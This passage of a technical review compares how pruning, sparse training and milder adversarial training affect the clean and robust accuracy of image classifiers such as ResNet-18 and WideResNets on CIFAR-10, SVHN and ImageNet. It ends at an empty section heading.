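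SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, gave the largest gain in clean accuracy. In the S2AP experiments of Piras and colleagues, plain HYDRA removed 80% of the weights from a dense robust WideResNet-28-4, raising its clean accuracy from 93.2% to 95.2% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.4% to 43.0%. The pruned network's clean accuracy is about a point below the 96% that Zhao and Wressnegger report for pruned normal networks of another design.

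A gain of two points on SVHN is hard to interpret because small changes in method move the result by seven points. HYDRA's robust accuracy fell to 36.3% with 90% of the weights removed, and adding S2AP at 80% sparsity cut clean accuracy to 88.5%.

Results on ImageNet are worse. Removing 90% of a ResNet-50's weights with HARP lowered its clean accuracy from 60.3% to 55.2% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.8% to 22.6%. Removing only 80%, with S2AP, raised clean accuracy to 62.4%. The effect on robustness is unclear because the two papers report different robust accuracies for the same dense network. Zhao and Wressnegger report 28.8%, but the S2AP paper reports 36.8%. Even a clean accuracy of 62.4% is almost 14 points below that of a normally trained ResNet-50.

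### Is the small gain due to pruning?

The pruned networks had more training than the dense ones. In the S2AP experiments, the dense network was trained for 100 epochs. The pruned network started from this network and had 20 more epochs to choose the mask and 100 of fine-tuning. S2AP also perturbs the weights during fine-tuning, which can improve robustness in dense networks too, but the dense network in the comparison was trained without it.

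A fair control would fine-tune the dense network in the same way for the same time, but the published comparisons don't include one. The result is hard to predict because robust overfitting can make further training harmful. If the dense network got worse while the pruned one improved, that would be good evidence that pruning acts as regularisation.

Piras and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 pruned with S2AP before fine-tuning it. With 90% of its weights removed and the rest unchanged, it had 49.6% robust accuracy, compared with 49.4% for the dense network. Fine-tuning raised the pruned network's robust accuracy to 50.3%. Pruning itself doesn't seem to have reduced robust accuracy here, and most of the small gain seems to have come from fine-tuning.

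Sehwag and colleagues found somewhat clearer gains with certified training, which aims to make robustness provable. Certified accuracy counts only images on which the network is proven to resist every attack within the budget, so a stronger attack can't lower it. With one such method, removing 90% of a network's weights raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 63.8% to 65.7% and certified accuracy at 2/255 from 47.7% to 49.6%. With another, clean accuracy rose from 58.0% to 59.1% and certified accuracy from 45.5% to 47.0%.

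These pruned networks beat their dense counterparts on both measures, although they also had extra training. Their clean accuracy is still about 30 points below that of ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers.

Pruning a large network works better than training a small one. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, a ResNet-18 with half the usual filters, adversarially trained from scratch, reached 77.3% clean and 47.3% robust accuracy. A full-width ResNet-18 pruned to the same size reached 81.8% and 48.0%. The researchers suggest that the extra weights help the network find a good solution during training, even if it can do without them afterwards.

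### Which results survive a common test?

The papers use different attacks and training procedures, so Piras and colleagues built a benchmark for their survey of adversarial pruning. They pruned 168 networks using the available code and tested them all with AutoAttack at perturbations of up to 8/255. Only nine of the 26 methods in the survey had originally been tested with AutoAttack.

Robust accuracy in the benchmark was 1.7 to 6.4 points lower than the PGD figures it was compared with from the original papers. For ResNet-18 pruned with ADMM, it was 43.7% in the benchmark and 47.0% in the original paper, even though the benchmark network kept more of its weights. Most of the difference is probably due to a weaker attack in the original tests, though some may come from pruning the networks again.

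The next table compares pruned ResNet-18s with the dense robust networks they were pruned from. PwoA (pruning without adversarial examples) replaces adversarial fine-tuning with distillation, which trains the pruned network to match the dense robust network's outputs.

| Method | Dense robust network | 90% of weights removed | Half the filters removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 79.1% / 44.4% | 80.5% / 43.7% | 79.3% / 42.7% |
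| HYDRA | 79.3% / 46.9% | 76.7% / 43.3% | – |
| HARP | 81.3% / 49.5% | 83.4% / 45.4% | 77.4% / 42.7% |
| PwoA | 81.3% / 49.5% | 83.3% / 45.4% | 83.4% / 44.8% |

No method in this table matches its dense robust network on both measures. ADMM comes closest, gaining 1.5 points of clean accuracy and losing 0.7 points of robust accuracy when it removes individual weights. Even the highest clean accuracy, 83.4%, is almost 12 points below that of the standard baseline, Zhao and Wressnegger's normally trained ResNet-18.

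HARP appears to have lowered robust accuracy by four points and raised clean accuracy by two, but the training method may explain these changes. The dense network's figures are the same as those Zhao and Wressnegger report for a network trained with TRADES. Their dense network trained with ordinary PGD training had 82.9% clean and 45.3% robust accuracy. These figures are very close to the pruned network's, so if the fine-tuning used ordinary PGD training, pruning did no harm.

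The later S2AP experiments, which used TRADES at every stage, support that reading. Plain HARP at 90% sparsity reached 81.6% clean accuracy and 49.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 81.6% and 49.4% for the dense network. HARP therefore seems to match dense adversarial training on CIFAR-10, as its paper claims, whereas HYDRA falls short in both sets of experiments.

PwoA raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy but reduced its robustness, a trade-off that a lower weight on the robust loss can also produce. With VGG-16, it reduced both. At 90% sparsity, clean accuracy fell from 80.2% to 67.5% and robust accuracy from 45.1% to 30.5%.

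The benchmark also shows that more complicated pruning methods don't always produce more robust networks. Removing the smallest weights, with LAMP setting the share removed from each layer, gave 42.2% robust accuracy on ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity. This was about one percentage point below HYDRA and better than some other methods that learn or estimate the importance of weights. The ranking also depends on how much an attack can change the input. HARP did best against small changes, and HYDRA did best against changes well above 8/255.

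### HYDRA on the public leaderboard

HYDRA can be checked separately on RobustBench, where its pruned WideResNet-28-10 has 88.98% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy. The dense WideResNet-28-10 from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* has 89.69% and 59.53%, so the pruned network is 0.7 percentage points behind on clean accuracy and 2.4 behind on robust accuracy.

Sehwag and colleagues say they used the adversarial training approach from that paper, which draws on extra unlabelled images, so the training methods are broadly the same. The two dense starting networks may still have differed. When Sehwag and colleagues removed 90% of the weights from a WideResNet-28-10, its robust accuracy under PGD fell by only 0.3 points. Differences in training could explain much of the larger gap on the leaderboard, or AutoAttack may have revealed damage that PGD missed.

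The normally trained WideResNet-28-10 of Raghunathan and colleagues is a good baseline for this network because it also used extra unlabelled images. Its clean accuracy was 96.4%. HYDRA's pruned network is 7.4 points below that, and the dense network is 6.7 points below. Both drops are smaller than those in the earlier tables, so the improvement comes from the larger network and the extra data rather than from pruning.

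### How much evidence is there for mild pruning?

There is very little evidence about the effect of removing up to half of a network's weights, because most researchers in this area want the smallest possible network. HARP's experiments on pruning individual weights start at 90% sparsity, as do HYDRA's main experiments. S2AP's experiments on convolutional networks start at 80%.

Even in the mildest ADMM result, most layers kept only about a quarter of their working weights. Ye and colleagues removed half the filters in each layer, which also removed half the inputs to the filters in the next layer.

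Results for halving the filters vary widely. Sehwag and colleagues report that HYDRA cut a VGG-16's robust accuracy from about 51% to 38.0% under PGD. In the S2AP experiments, plain HYDRA reduced a VGG-16's computation fourfold, which is roughly what halving every layer's filters would save. The pruned network had 47.0% robust accuracy, slightly above the dense network's 45.1%. Since the method and architecture were the same, the training details must matter a lot.

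The S2AP paper is also the only one of these studies to report results for adversarially trained networks pruned and fine-tuned at 20% to 50% sparsity of individual weights. Those results are for a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10.

| Sparsity | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63.9% / 26.5% | 64.5% / 27.9% |
| 40% | 63.9% / 25.3% | 64.1% / 26.3% |
| 50% | 63.0% / 24.7% | 63.9% / 25.9% |

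The paper gives no figures for the dense transformer, so we can't tell from these results whether mild pruning helped or hurt. Robust accuracy falls steadily as sparsity rises, the opposite of what one would expect if removing up to half the weights reduced overfitting. The transformer is also a poor model to generalise from, since its clean accuracy is nearly 20 points below that of the robust ResNet-18s.

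Sehwag and colleagues pruned 50% of the weights in an adversarially trained VGG-16, without fine-tuning. A pruning mask chosen for robustness kept robust accuracy at 51.4%, compared with 51.9% for the dense network. A different mask, chosen for clean accuracy, raised clean accuracy to 94.1%, 0.9 points below the normally trained network.

The second result is remarkable because it means removing weights can undo most of the damage adversarial training does to clean accuracy. But the paper reports only one measure for each mask. The mask with 94.1% clean accuracy probably lost most of the network's robustness, since the researchers chose it without regard to attacks. It would be more useful to test a mask chosen for both clean accuracy and robustness, and the pruned network could then be fine-tuned.

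### Does fine-tuning matter more than the choice of weights?

*Beyond Pruning Criteria* comes closest to combining mild pruning, mild adversarial training and fine-tuning. The researchers removed between 10% and 80% of the channels from several kinds of network. They compared five pruning rules, including one that chose channels at random, and found that the choice of rule made little difference.

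The amount of pruning mattered more. Pruning less than 50% often improved performance slightly. Clean and robust accuracy both began to fall beyond about 60–70%, and past 70% fine-tuning could not fully restore them.

The paper's method first measures each layer's sensitivity by changing its weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss on attacked images and recording how much the loss rises. It then prunes a share of each layer's channels that is inversely proportional to the layer's sensitivity, subject to a cap. Fine-tuning uses the ordinary training images plus a smaller set of attacked images, 20% of those the method generates. The attack is FGSM with a budget of 2/255, so the adversarial training is moderate.

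The evaluation is too weak to show that the recipe works. The researchers tested robustness at 8/255 with FGSM and 20-step PGD, but not with AutoAttack. Single-step training at a quarter of the test budget is unlikely to give much robustness against a strong attack. The slight improvements they claim below 50% are for pruned networks over unpruned ones, so they don't show that a strongly robust network can match the standard baseline.

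HYDRA and HARP gained a lot from better pruning rules, which seems to conflict with the finding that the rule hardly matters. Differences in sparsity explain much of the disagreement. On VGG-16, HYDRA's advantage over removing the smallest weights was 7.6 points of robust accuracy at 99% sparsity, 3.5 at 95% and 1.8 at 90%. If the trend continues, the choice of rule should make little difference at 50%.

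Learning a pruning mask against attacks also reduces the need for fine-tuning. With simple filter removal, Ye and colleagues got no useful accuracy until they retrained the network. With S2AP's learned mask, fine-tuning added less than one point of robustness to a ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity. Fine-tuning is therefore the most important step mainly when a simple rule chooses the weights.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on whether it uses clean or attacked images. In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning compressed robust networks on clean images helped restore clean accuracy but greatly reduced robustness. Fine-tuning on attacked images improved robustness in all their small-scale comparisons.

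### Pruning before adversarial training

Thorsteinsson and colleagues also reversed the usual order by training a network normally, compressing it, and only then fine-tuning it on attacked images for a few epochs. This avoids a full run of adversarial training and starts from a network with high clean accuracy.

Researchers first tried removing 10% to 90% of the filters in a small network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. They then chose 80% for their main experiments, which covered six datasets, including CIFAR-10, and used wide residual networks and vision transformers. They report that the compressed networks can become about as robust as dense ones adversarially trained from scratch.

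That result concerns robustness relative to a dense robust network, and the comparison was fairly undemanding. Full adversarial training lasted only 20 epochs, compared with 100 in the HARP and S2AP experiments, and the main tests used only the two gradient-following attacks in AutoAttack. The study also trained dense normal networks, which provide a standard baseline, but its central claim is about robustness and efficiency, not keeping that baseline's clean accuracy.

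Ye and colleagues argued that pruning before adversarial training isn't feasible. They observed that adversarially trained networks have fewer weights near zero than normally trained ones, and that smaller networks do worse when adversarially trained. But they trained their small networks from scratch, whereas Thorsteinsson and colleagues' networks kept useful weights from normal training. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out pruning first, particularly at mild sparsity, where much more of the original network remains.

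HYDRA shows that pruning alone can make a normally trained network much more robust. Sehwag and colleagues started with a normally trained VGG-16 that had 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. They removed half of its weights, learning which ones to remove by attacking the pruned network at each step, and left the rest unchanged. Robust accuracy under PGD rose to 43.5%, compared with 51.9% for an adversarially trained VGG-16.

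Choosing the mask was itself a form of adversarial training, unlike the pruning of normal networks described earlier, which used no attacked images. Sehwag and colleagues don't report the pruned network's clean accuracy. If it stayed near 95%, this would be the best result in the field, but the network more likely lost accuracy, as other adversarially trained networks do, because its mask was trained only to resist attacks.

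## Does keeping the network sparse during adversarial training help?

A network that stays sparse throughout adversarial training takes less computation to train than a dense one. It also loses less robustness late in training, though the difference is very small at mild sparsity. Stopping a dense network's training earlier avoids more of this late loss of robustness. The sparse networks are also about 12 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than a normally trained ResNet-18.

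### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found robust overfitting on every dataset tested. Training began with large weight updates and sharply reduced their size at set points. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. It fell by 6.6 points on SVHN, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet.

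Clean accuracy can keep rising while robust accuracy falls. When Chen and colleagues trained a dense ResNet-18, its clean accuracy rose by 2.2 points while its robust accuracy fell late in training. By the end, robust accuracy was about 82% on the training images, nearly twice as high as on the test images.

The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training when robust accuracy on held-out images is highest. Using 1,000 held-out images to choose that point, Rice and colleagues got 53.1% robust accuracy from a ResNet-18 whose highest robust accuracy on the test images was 53.3%. Ordinary adversarial training with early stopping did as well as TRADES. Any other remedy therefore has to outperform a dense network trained with early stopping.

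Experiments by Rice and colleagues give little support to the idea that sparsity helps by leaving a network fewer adjustable weights with which to memorise its training images. With an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of the weights to the loss and so pushes many of them towards zero, robust accuracy peaked at 51.4% and ended at 47.0%, compared with 53.1% from early stopping. Varying the width of a wide ResNet didn't remove the overfitting either, and wider networks had higher peak robust accuracy.

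### How Robust Bird and Flying Bird work

Chen and colleagues tested whether a better choice of weights would change this. Their first method, Robust Bird, relies on the lottery ticket hypothesis. As *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) describes it, the hypothesis is that any dense network with random starting weights contains a smaller network, or "ticket", that can match the dense network's accuracy when trained alone. Robust Bird looks for a ticket early in normal training, which is much cheaper than adversarial training:

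1. Train the dense network normally. After each epoch, record the mask that would remove the smallest weights, for example the smallest 80%.
2. Compare each mask with the one before. The masks (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) differ in two of five places, a distance of 0.4. Stop when the distance has stayed below 0.1 for several epochs.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their starting values and train only those adversarially, with the mask fixed.

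Flying Bird starts adversarial training with a random mask, without a normal training stage first, and keeps changing the mask as it trains. Every 2,000 updates, it removes the remaining weights that are smallest in magnitude and restores an equal number of missing ones. It restores those with the largest gradients in magnitude, because changing them would lower the loss fastest. For example, if the remaining weights are 0.80, 0.31 and −0.62, and two missing weights have gradients of 0.1 and −0.9, swapping one weight would remove 0.31 and restore the weight whose gradient is −0.9. Restored weights start at zero. The share of weights swapped starts at 50% and shrinks during training.

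Flying Bird+ also adjusts the sparsity. It removes more weights than usual if the gap between robust accuracy on training and held-out images has widened in most of the recent epochs, and restores more than usual if the loss on held-out images has stopped improving. Chen and colleagues label these networks by their starting sparsity, but the one that started at 80% was probably much sparser by the end of training, since it needed half as much computation per image as Flying Bird at a fixed 80%.

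### What the sparse networks gained

The table shows clean accuracy, followed by robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The "best" checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images.

| Network | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 81.15% / 51.10% | 83.38% / 43.61% |
| Small dense network, same number of weights as at 80% sparsity | 76.64% / 49.04% | 80.77% / 44.18% |
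| Random fixed mask, 80% sparsity | 77.75% / 49.32% | 81.27% / 43.97% |
| Robust Bird, 80% | 78.46% / 50.18% | 82.42% / 46.10% |
| Flying Bird, 80% | 80.55% / 51.62% | 83.17% / 46.37% |
| Flying Bird+, from 80% | 80.74% / 51.70% | 83.16% / 47.51% |
| Flying Bird+, from 90% | 79.95% / 50.88% | 82.65% / 49.27% |

At the end of training, Flying Bird+, started at 80% sparsity, has 3.9 points higher robust accuracy than the dense network and is almost as accurate on clean images. At the best checkpoint, it leads in robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, not much more than the sampling error of about 0.5 points for 10,000 test images. Under AutoAttack, Flying Bird+ is slightly behind the dense network at the best checkpoint (47.06% against 47.41%) but ahead at the end of training (44.09% against 41.59%).

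Sparsity therefore helps mostly by reducing overfitting, and early stopping reduces overfitting more. Stopping the dense network at its best checkpoint preserves 7.5 points of robust accuracy, almost twice what sparsity adds at the end of training.

Having fewer weights isn't enough to match Flying Bird+. At the best checkpoint, the small dense network is 4.1 points less accurate than Flying Bird+ on clean images and 2.7 points less robust. An even smaller dense network, matched to 90% sparsity, lost only 1.3 points of robust accuracy late in training, but its robust accuracy peaked at 46.8%. A small late loss can mean that the network never became very robust.

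Chen and colleagues emphasise the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, which Flying Bird+ narrows from 38.8 to 23.9 points. Only 3.9 points of that reduction come from higher robust accuracy on test images, while the other 11 come from lower robust accuracy on training images, which doesn't help a user.

Keeping the network sparse did not bring its clean accuracy closer to that of Bunzel's normally trained ResNet-18. The best checkpoint of Flying Bird+ from 80% sparsity is 12.3 points less accurate on clean data, a slightly larger gap than the dense robust network's.

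The clearer advantage is that sparse training takes less computation. Chen and colleagues calculated that Flying Bird+ needed 84% fewer arithmetic operations for training than the dense network. The time saved may be much smaller, because ordinary hardware often can't skip individual zero weights efficiently.

### Could less overfitting raise clean accuracy?

Early stopping gives up the clean accuracy that a network gains late in training. If sparsity slows robust overfitting, the best checkpoint could come later and keep some of that gain.

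On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the dense ResNet-18 had 43.57% clean and 20.84% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint. Flying Bird at 80% sparsity had 45.95% and 20.34%, so its clean accuracy was 2.4 points higher and its robust accuracy half a point lower. By the end of training, clean accuracy was almost the same, at 46.64% for the dense network and 46.86% for the sparse one. The sparse network was probably just closer to its final clean accuracy at its best checkpoint.

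The results were similar for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. At the best checkpoint, Flying Bird+ starting from 90% sparsity was as robust as the dense network and had 1.9 points more clean accuracy. At the end of training, its clean accuracy was 0.6 points lower than the dense network's.

If this explanation is right, the gain is at most the clean accuracy that the dense network adds after its best checkpoint. That was 2.2 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 2.9 for VGG-16 and 3.1 on Tiny-ImageNet. Even recovering all of it would leave most of the 12-point loss on CIFAR-10.

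### Mild sparsity and larger networks

Chen and colleagues also tried Flying Bird+ from 40% sparsity, which is in the mild range. The first two columns of figures show clean and robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, and the last two show how much robust accuracy had fallen by the end of training.

| Network and dataset | Dense | 40% sparse | Late fall, dense | Late fall, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
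| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.15% / 51.10% | 81.51% / 51.25% | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 52.03% / 26.93% | 52.34% / 27.35% | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 76.84% / 48.33% | 77.03% / 49.13% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 46.11% / 22.76% | 45.20% / 23.21% | 4.7 | 5.3 |

Robust accuracy at the best checkpoint rose in all four cases, by 0.2 to 0.8 points, and clean accuracy rose slightly in three, so mild sparsity seems harmless and may help a little. But the drop in robustness late in training was about as large as before, so reduced overfitting probably doesn't explain the gains. The gains are also small enough to disappear under AutoAttack, as the gain at 80% sparsity did.

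Larger networks seem to need much more sparsity before overfitting decreases. Late in training, a dense WideResNet-34-10 lost 7.9 points of robust accuracy. With Flying Bird+, it lost 8.5 points starting from 80% sparsity and 7.3 starting from 90%. This may be because the number of remaining weights matters more than the fraction removed. A WideResNet-34-10 has about 46 million weights, so at 90% sparsity it has about 4.6 million, roughly as many as a ResNet-18 at 60% sparsity. At that sparsity, Flying Bird+ reduced the ResNet-18's late loss only from 7.5 to 6.3 points.

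Sparsity probably helps even less with the strongest robust networks, which are large and train on the kind of generated images that Wang and colleagues used to remove robust overfitting.

### Robust lottery tickets

Robust Bird takes its mask from a network trained without adversarial examples. On CIFAR-100 at 90% sparsity, these masks led to slightly higher robust accuracy than masks from adversarial training (25.8% against 25.3% at the best checkpoint), but lower clean accuracy (49.4% against 52.0%).

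*Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) had already found that tickets from non-robust or weakly robust networks could become strongly robust. Using a lower learning rate (smaller weight updates) while searching for the ticket made it learn faster afterwards. This cut the total time for pruning and adversarial training by up to 49% for a WideResNet-34-10 with 80% of its weights removed. Both sets of results weaken the argument by Ye and colleagues that pruning before adversarial training isn't feasible.

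A mask can provide robustness without training the weights. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021) describes a search for robust subnetworks inside networks with random weights, though the search is itself a form of training, as with HYDRA's masks. On CIFAR-10, it reports 51.39% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD for a WideResNet-32 with 90% of its weights removed. An earlier method that did train the weights reached 50.48% at 80% sparsity.

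Other tickets have matched or beaten dense networks on robustness. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* cites a 2019 study by Cosentino and colleagues in which tickets with up to about 96% of the weights removed could outperform the original network under attack. In *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets* (2022), a small network that kept 3% of its weights reached about 98% clean and 96% robust accuracy on MNIST, close to the dense network's results. MNIST is a weak test of whether tickets preserve clean accuracy, because adversarial training lowers it so little there.

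Finding good tickets before training remains difficult. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* calls the approach impractical despite years of work, and quotes Jonathan Frankle, who first proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, as saying he no longer recommends it as a research area. Robust Bird searches for tickets with little compute, but at the best checkpoint its ResNet-18 at 80% sparsity had 2.7 points less clean accuracy than the dense robust network.

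### Other ways to train a sparse robust network

Kundu, Nazemi and colleagues (2020), in *A Tunable Robust Pruning Framework Through Dynamic Network Rewiring of DNNs*, developed a method that resembles Flying Bird. After each epoch, it removes small weights and restores others, restoring more in layers where recent updates have been large. Half of its loss comes from clean images and half from attacked ones, so its adversarial training is moderate in one sense.

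A ResNet-18 with about 95% of its weights removed reached 87.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.4% robust accuracy under a PGD attack of only seven steps. This is the highest clean accuracy among the sparse ResNet-18s described here, but the milder loss may explain much of it. Kundu and colleagues also reported results from the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy on the test images, which favours clean accuracy. The paper's results for normal training imply a baseline of 94.9%, so the sparse network still lost 7.6 points.

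In 2021, Vemparala, Fasfous and colleagues trained the mask together with the weights in *Adversarial Robust Model Compression using In-Train Pruning*. Each channel has an adjustable score, and the network uses the channel only if its score is positive. A penalty on computation pushes scores down until the network is small enough. They used fast single-step attacks for the adversarial training.

When Vemparala and colleagues halved the computation of a ResNet-56, its clean accuracy rose from 84.0% to 84.6% and its robust accuracy fell from 38.5% to 36.8%. A normally trained ResNet-56 had 93.6% clean accuracy. They say their method is about as robust as pruning after training, but here pruning after training gave 41.8% robust accuracy, five points more. It also gave a lower clean accuracy, 81.9%, so neither method was better on both measures.

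A third approach, Twin-Rep, represents each weight θ as the product of two trainable numbers, a and b. Small factors give much smaller products, since 0.1 × 0.1 is 0.01. Training also penalises a² + b², whose smallest value for a given θ is 2|θ|, so the penalty can act like the ℓ1 penalty that Rice and colleagues tried. After some epochs, Twin-Rep removes the weights with the smallest products and continues training the rest.

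*Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Twin-Rep and compared it with HYDRA and Bayesian connectivity sampling. Bayesian connectivity sampling keeps the network sparse from the start, and *Balance is Essence* (2023) describes it as removing all negative weights and adding new ones at random. With 90% of a VGG-16's weights removed and 500,000 extra images, Twin-Rep reached 81.4% clean accuracy and 47.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 80.5% and 45.5% for HYDRA and 80.9% and 45.0% for Bayesian sampling. Twin-Rep's lead was larger at 99% sparsity, but it tied with HYDRA on a WideResNet-28-4 at 90%.

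The next table compares these networks with normally trained ones on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracies come from different attacks, so they aren't comparable between rows.

| Method and network | Clean accuracy after normal training | Sparse robust network, clean / robust | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic rewiring, ResNet-18 | 94.9% | 87.3% / 47.4% | 7.6 points |
| In-train pruning, ResNet-56 | 93.6% | 84.6% / 36.8% | 9.0 points |
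| Flying Bird+ from 80%, ResNet-18 | 93.0% | 80.7% / 51.7% | 12.3 points |
| Twin-Rep, VGG-16 | 95.0% | 81.4% / 47.1% | 13.6 points |

The baselines for Flying Bird+ and Twin-Rep come from other papers, by Bunzel and by Sehwag and colleagues.

### Have other researchers confirmed the benefit?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran the closest independent test in *Are Sparse Neural Networks Better Hard Sample Learners?* They adversarially trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, using five ways of making a network sparse. At 90% sparsity, most of the sparse networks had similar clean accuracy to the dense ones and higher robust accuracy. The best method overall was similar to Flying Bird but restored weights at random. In most cases, sparse networks also did better than dense ones when trained on only half the images.

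However, Xiao and colleagues compared the networks only at the end of training, when a dense network has already overfitted. Their results support the finding that sparsity reduces the loss of robustness late in training, but they don't show that a sparse network beats a dense one with early stopping.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication in 2025 or 2026. Sazdar and colleagues tested sparse networks in 2026, but without adversarial training. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) warns that the robustness of sparse networks drops dramatically at high sparsity. Chen and colleagues saw only a modest drop with Flying Bird+, from 51.7% robust accuracy at 80% starting sparsity to 49.4% at 95%. Twin-Rep's VGG-16 fell further, from 47.1% at 90% sparsity to 42.1% at 99%.

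## How much accuracy does milder adversarial training save?

On CIFAR-10, halving the attack budget used in training recovers 40–50% of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training and sacrifices about 15% of the robustness at 8/255. But a network trained mildly enough to stay within two points of the standard baseline's clean accuracy loses more than three-quarters of its robustness. Milder training therefore mostly exchanges robustness for clean accuracy. A few methods improve the trade-off itself, usually slightly, and several of the larger reported improvements shrank or disappeared under stronger attacks.

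### A smaller training budget

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. Hou and Liu trained two architectures on CIFAR-10 at five perturbation budgets and tested every network with AutoAttack. The robust accuracies below are all measured at 8/255.

| Training budget | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, robust |
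|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal training) | 95.09% | 0.00% | 95.37% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 7.12% | 94.67% | 7.42% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 17.95% | 93.22% | 19.96% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 26.78% | 90.91% | 31.49% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 31.29% | 86.40% | 37.51% |

Going from 8/255 to 4/255, the ResNet-18 loses about one point of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it gains. That loss rises to 3.4 points from 4/255 to 2/255, and to 5.5 from 2/255 to 1/255. The wide network follows the same pattern, losing 1.3, 5.0 and 8.6 points over the same three steps.

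These robust accuracies are low; other researchers get about 47% from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under the same attack. Hou and Liu trained for 200 epochs and describe no early stopping, so robust overfitting may explain much of the difference. If early stopping helped the 8/255 network most, reducing the perturbation budget would lower robustness by more than the table shows.

A smaller perturbation budget makes more sense for someone who expects only weaker attacks. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the wide network trained at 4/255 scores 63.1%, compared with 60.9% for the one trained at 8/255. The network trained at 4/255 is also 4.5 points more accurate on clean images.

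The clean accuracy lost to very mild adversarial training varies between datasets. A ResNet-18 trained at 1/255 loses 5.6 points on CIFAR-100 but only 0.2 on Tiny-ImageNet. The Tiny-ImageNet network's accuracy is just 7.2% under PGD at 8/255.

### A lower weight on robustness

TRADES has a different control, a weight β on the part of the loss that penalises different answers for clean and attacked images. The usual setting for CIFAR-10 is β = 6, according to *SORA* (2026), which is strict. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.7% clean and 47.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained this way, compared with 82.9% and 46.7% for ordinary adversarial training.

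In the original TRADES experiments, lowering β from 5 to 1 raised clean accuracy by 5.3 points and reduced robust accuracy by 6.0, about the same trade-off as halving the budget. The trade-off can be better when data is plentiful. Pang and colleagues had plentiful data and lost almost no robustness when they halved β.

TRADES is unreliable when β, the weight on its robustness term, is very low. The TRADES paper reported 26.5% robust accuracy under PGD at β = 0.1, but Hou and Liu got 3.3% at β = 0.2, with almost the same clean accuracy of about 91%. In *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, Levi and Kontorovich (2024) found that TRADES stopped producing robust networks when β was below 0.1. Training with a smaller perturbation budget looks safer. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 trained at 2/255 had 91.1% clean accuracy and 28.7% robust accuracy under PGD.

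Another way to lower the weight is to average the losses on clean and attacked images, as Kundu and colleagues did for their very sparse ResNet-18. RobustBench lists that network's robust accuracy as 40.4% under AutoAttack, seven points below the PGD accuracy reported in its paper. Its clean accuracy is 4.4 points higher than that of the dense ResNet-18 from *Robust Alignment*, and its robust accuracy is 6.3 points lower. Halving the attack budget used to train a dense network gives a similar trade-off, so pruning seems to have added little to the effect of milder training.

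### Stopping the attack early

Friendly adversarial training keeps the full perturbation budget but stops many attacks before they reach full strength. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* that a full attack can push an image well past the decision boundary, in among clean images of another class. The network then has to fit conflicting labels in the same region, which hurts its clean accuracy.

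Their version of PGD stops τ steps after the network first gives a wrong answer. In the toy example at the start of this report, the answer changed at step 2. With τ = 0, training would use the point from that step, (0.42, 0.48), where the loss is 0.75. A full attack would continue to (0.40, 0.50), where the loss is 0.80. Stopping early also saves computation. If the network never gives a wrong answer, the attack runs for all its steps, so training becomes harder as the network becomes more robust.

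On RobustBench, Zhang and colleagues' WideResNet-34-10, trained with friendly adversarial training, has 84.5% clean and 53.5% robust accuracy. A TRADES network with the same architecture has almost the same results, 84.9% and 53.1%. Levi and Kontorovich's normally trained WideResNet-34-10 reached 95.4% clean accuracy, almost 11 points more than Zhang and colleagues' network. Compared with normal training, then, the RobustBench result doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a network can become robust without compromising its clean accuracy. A smaller τ might preserve more clean accuracy, but would probably reduce robustness.

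### A separate budget for each image

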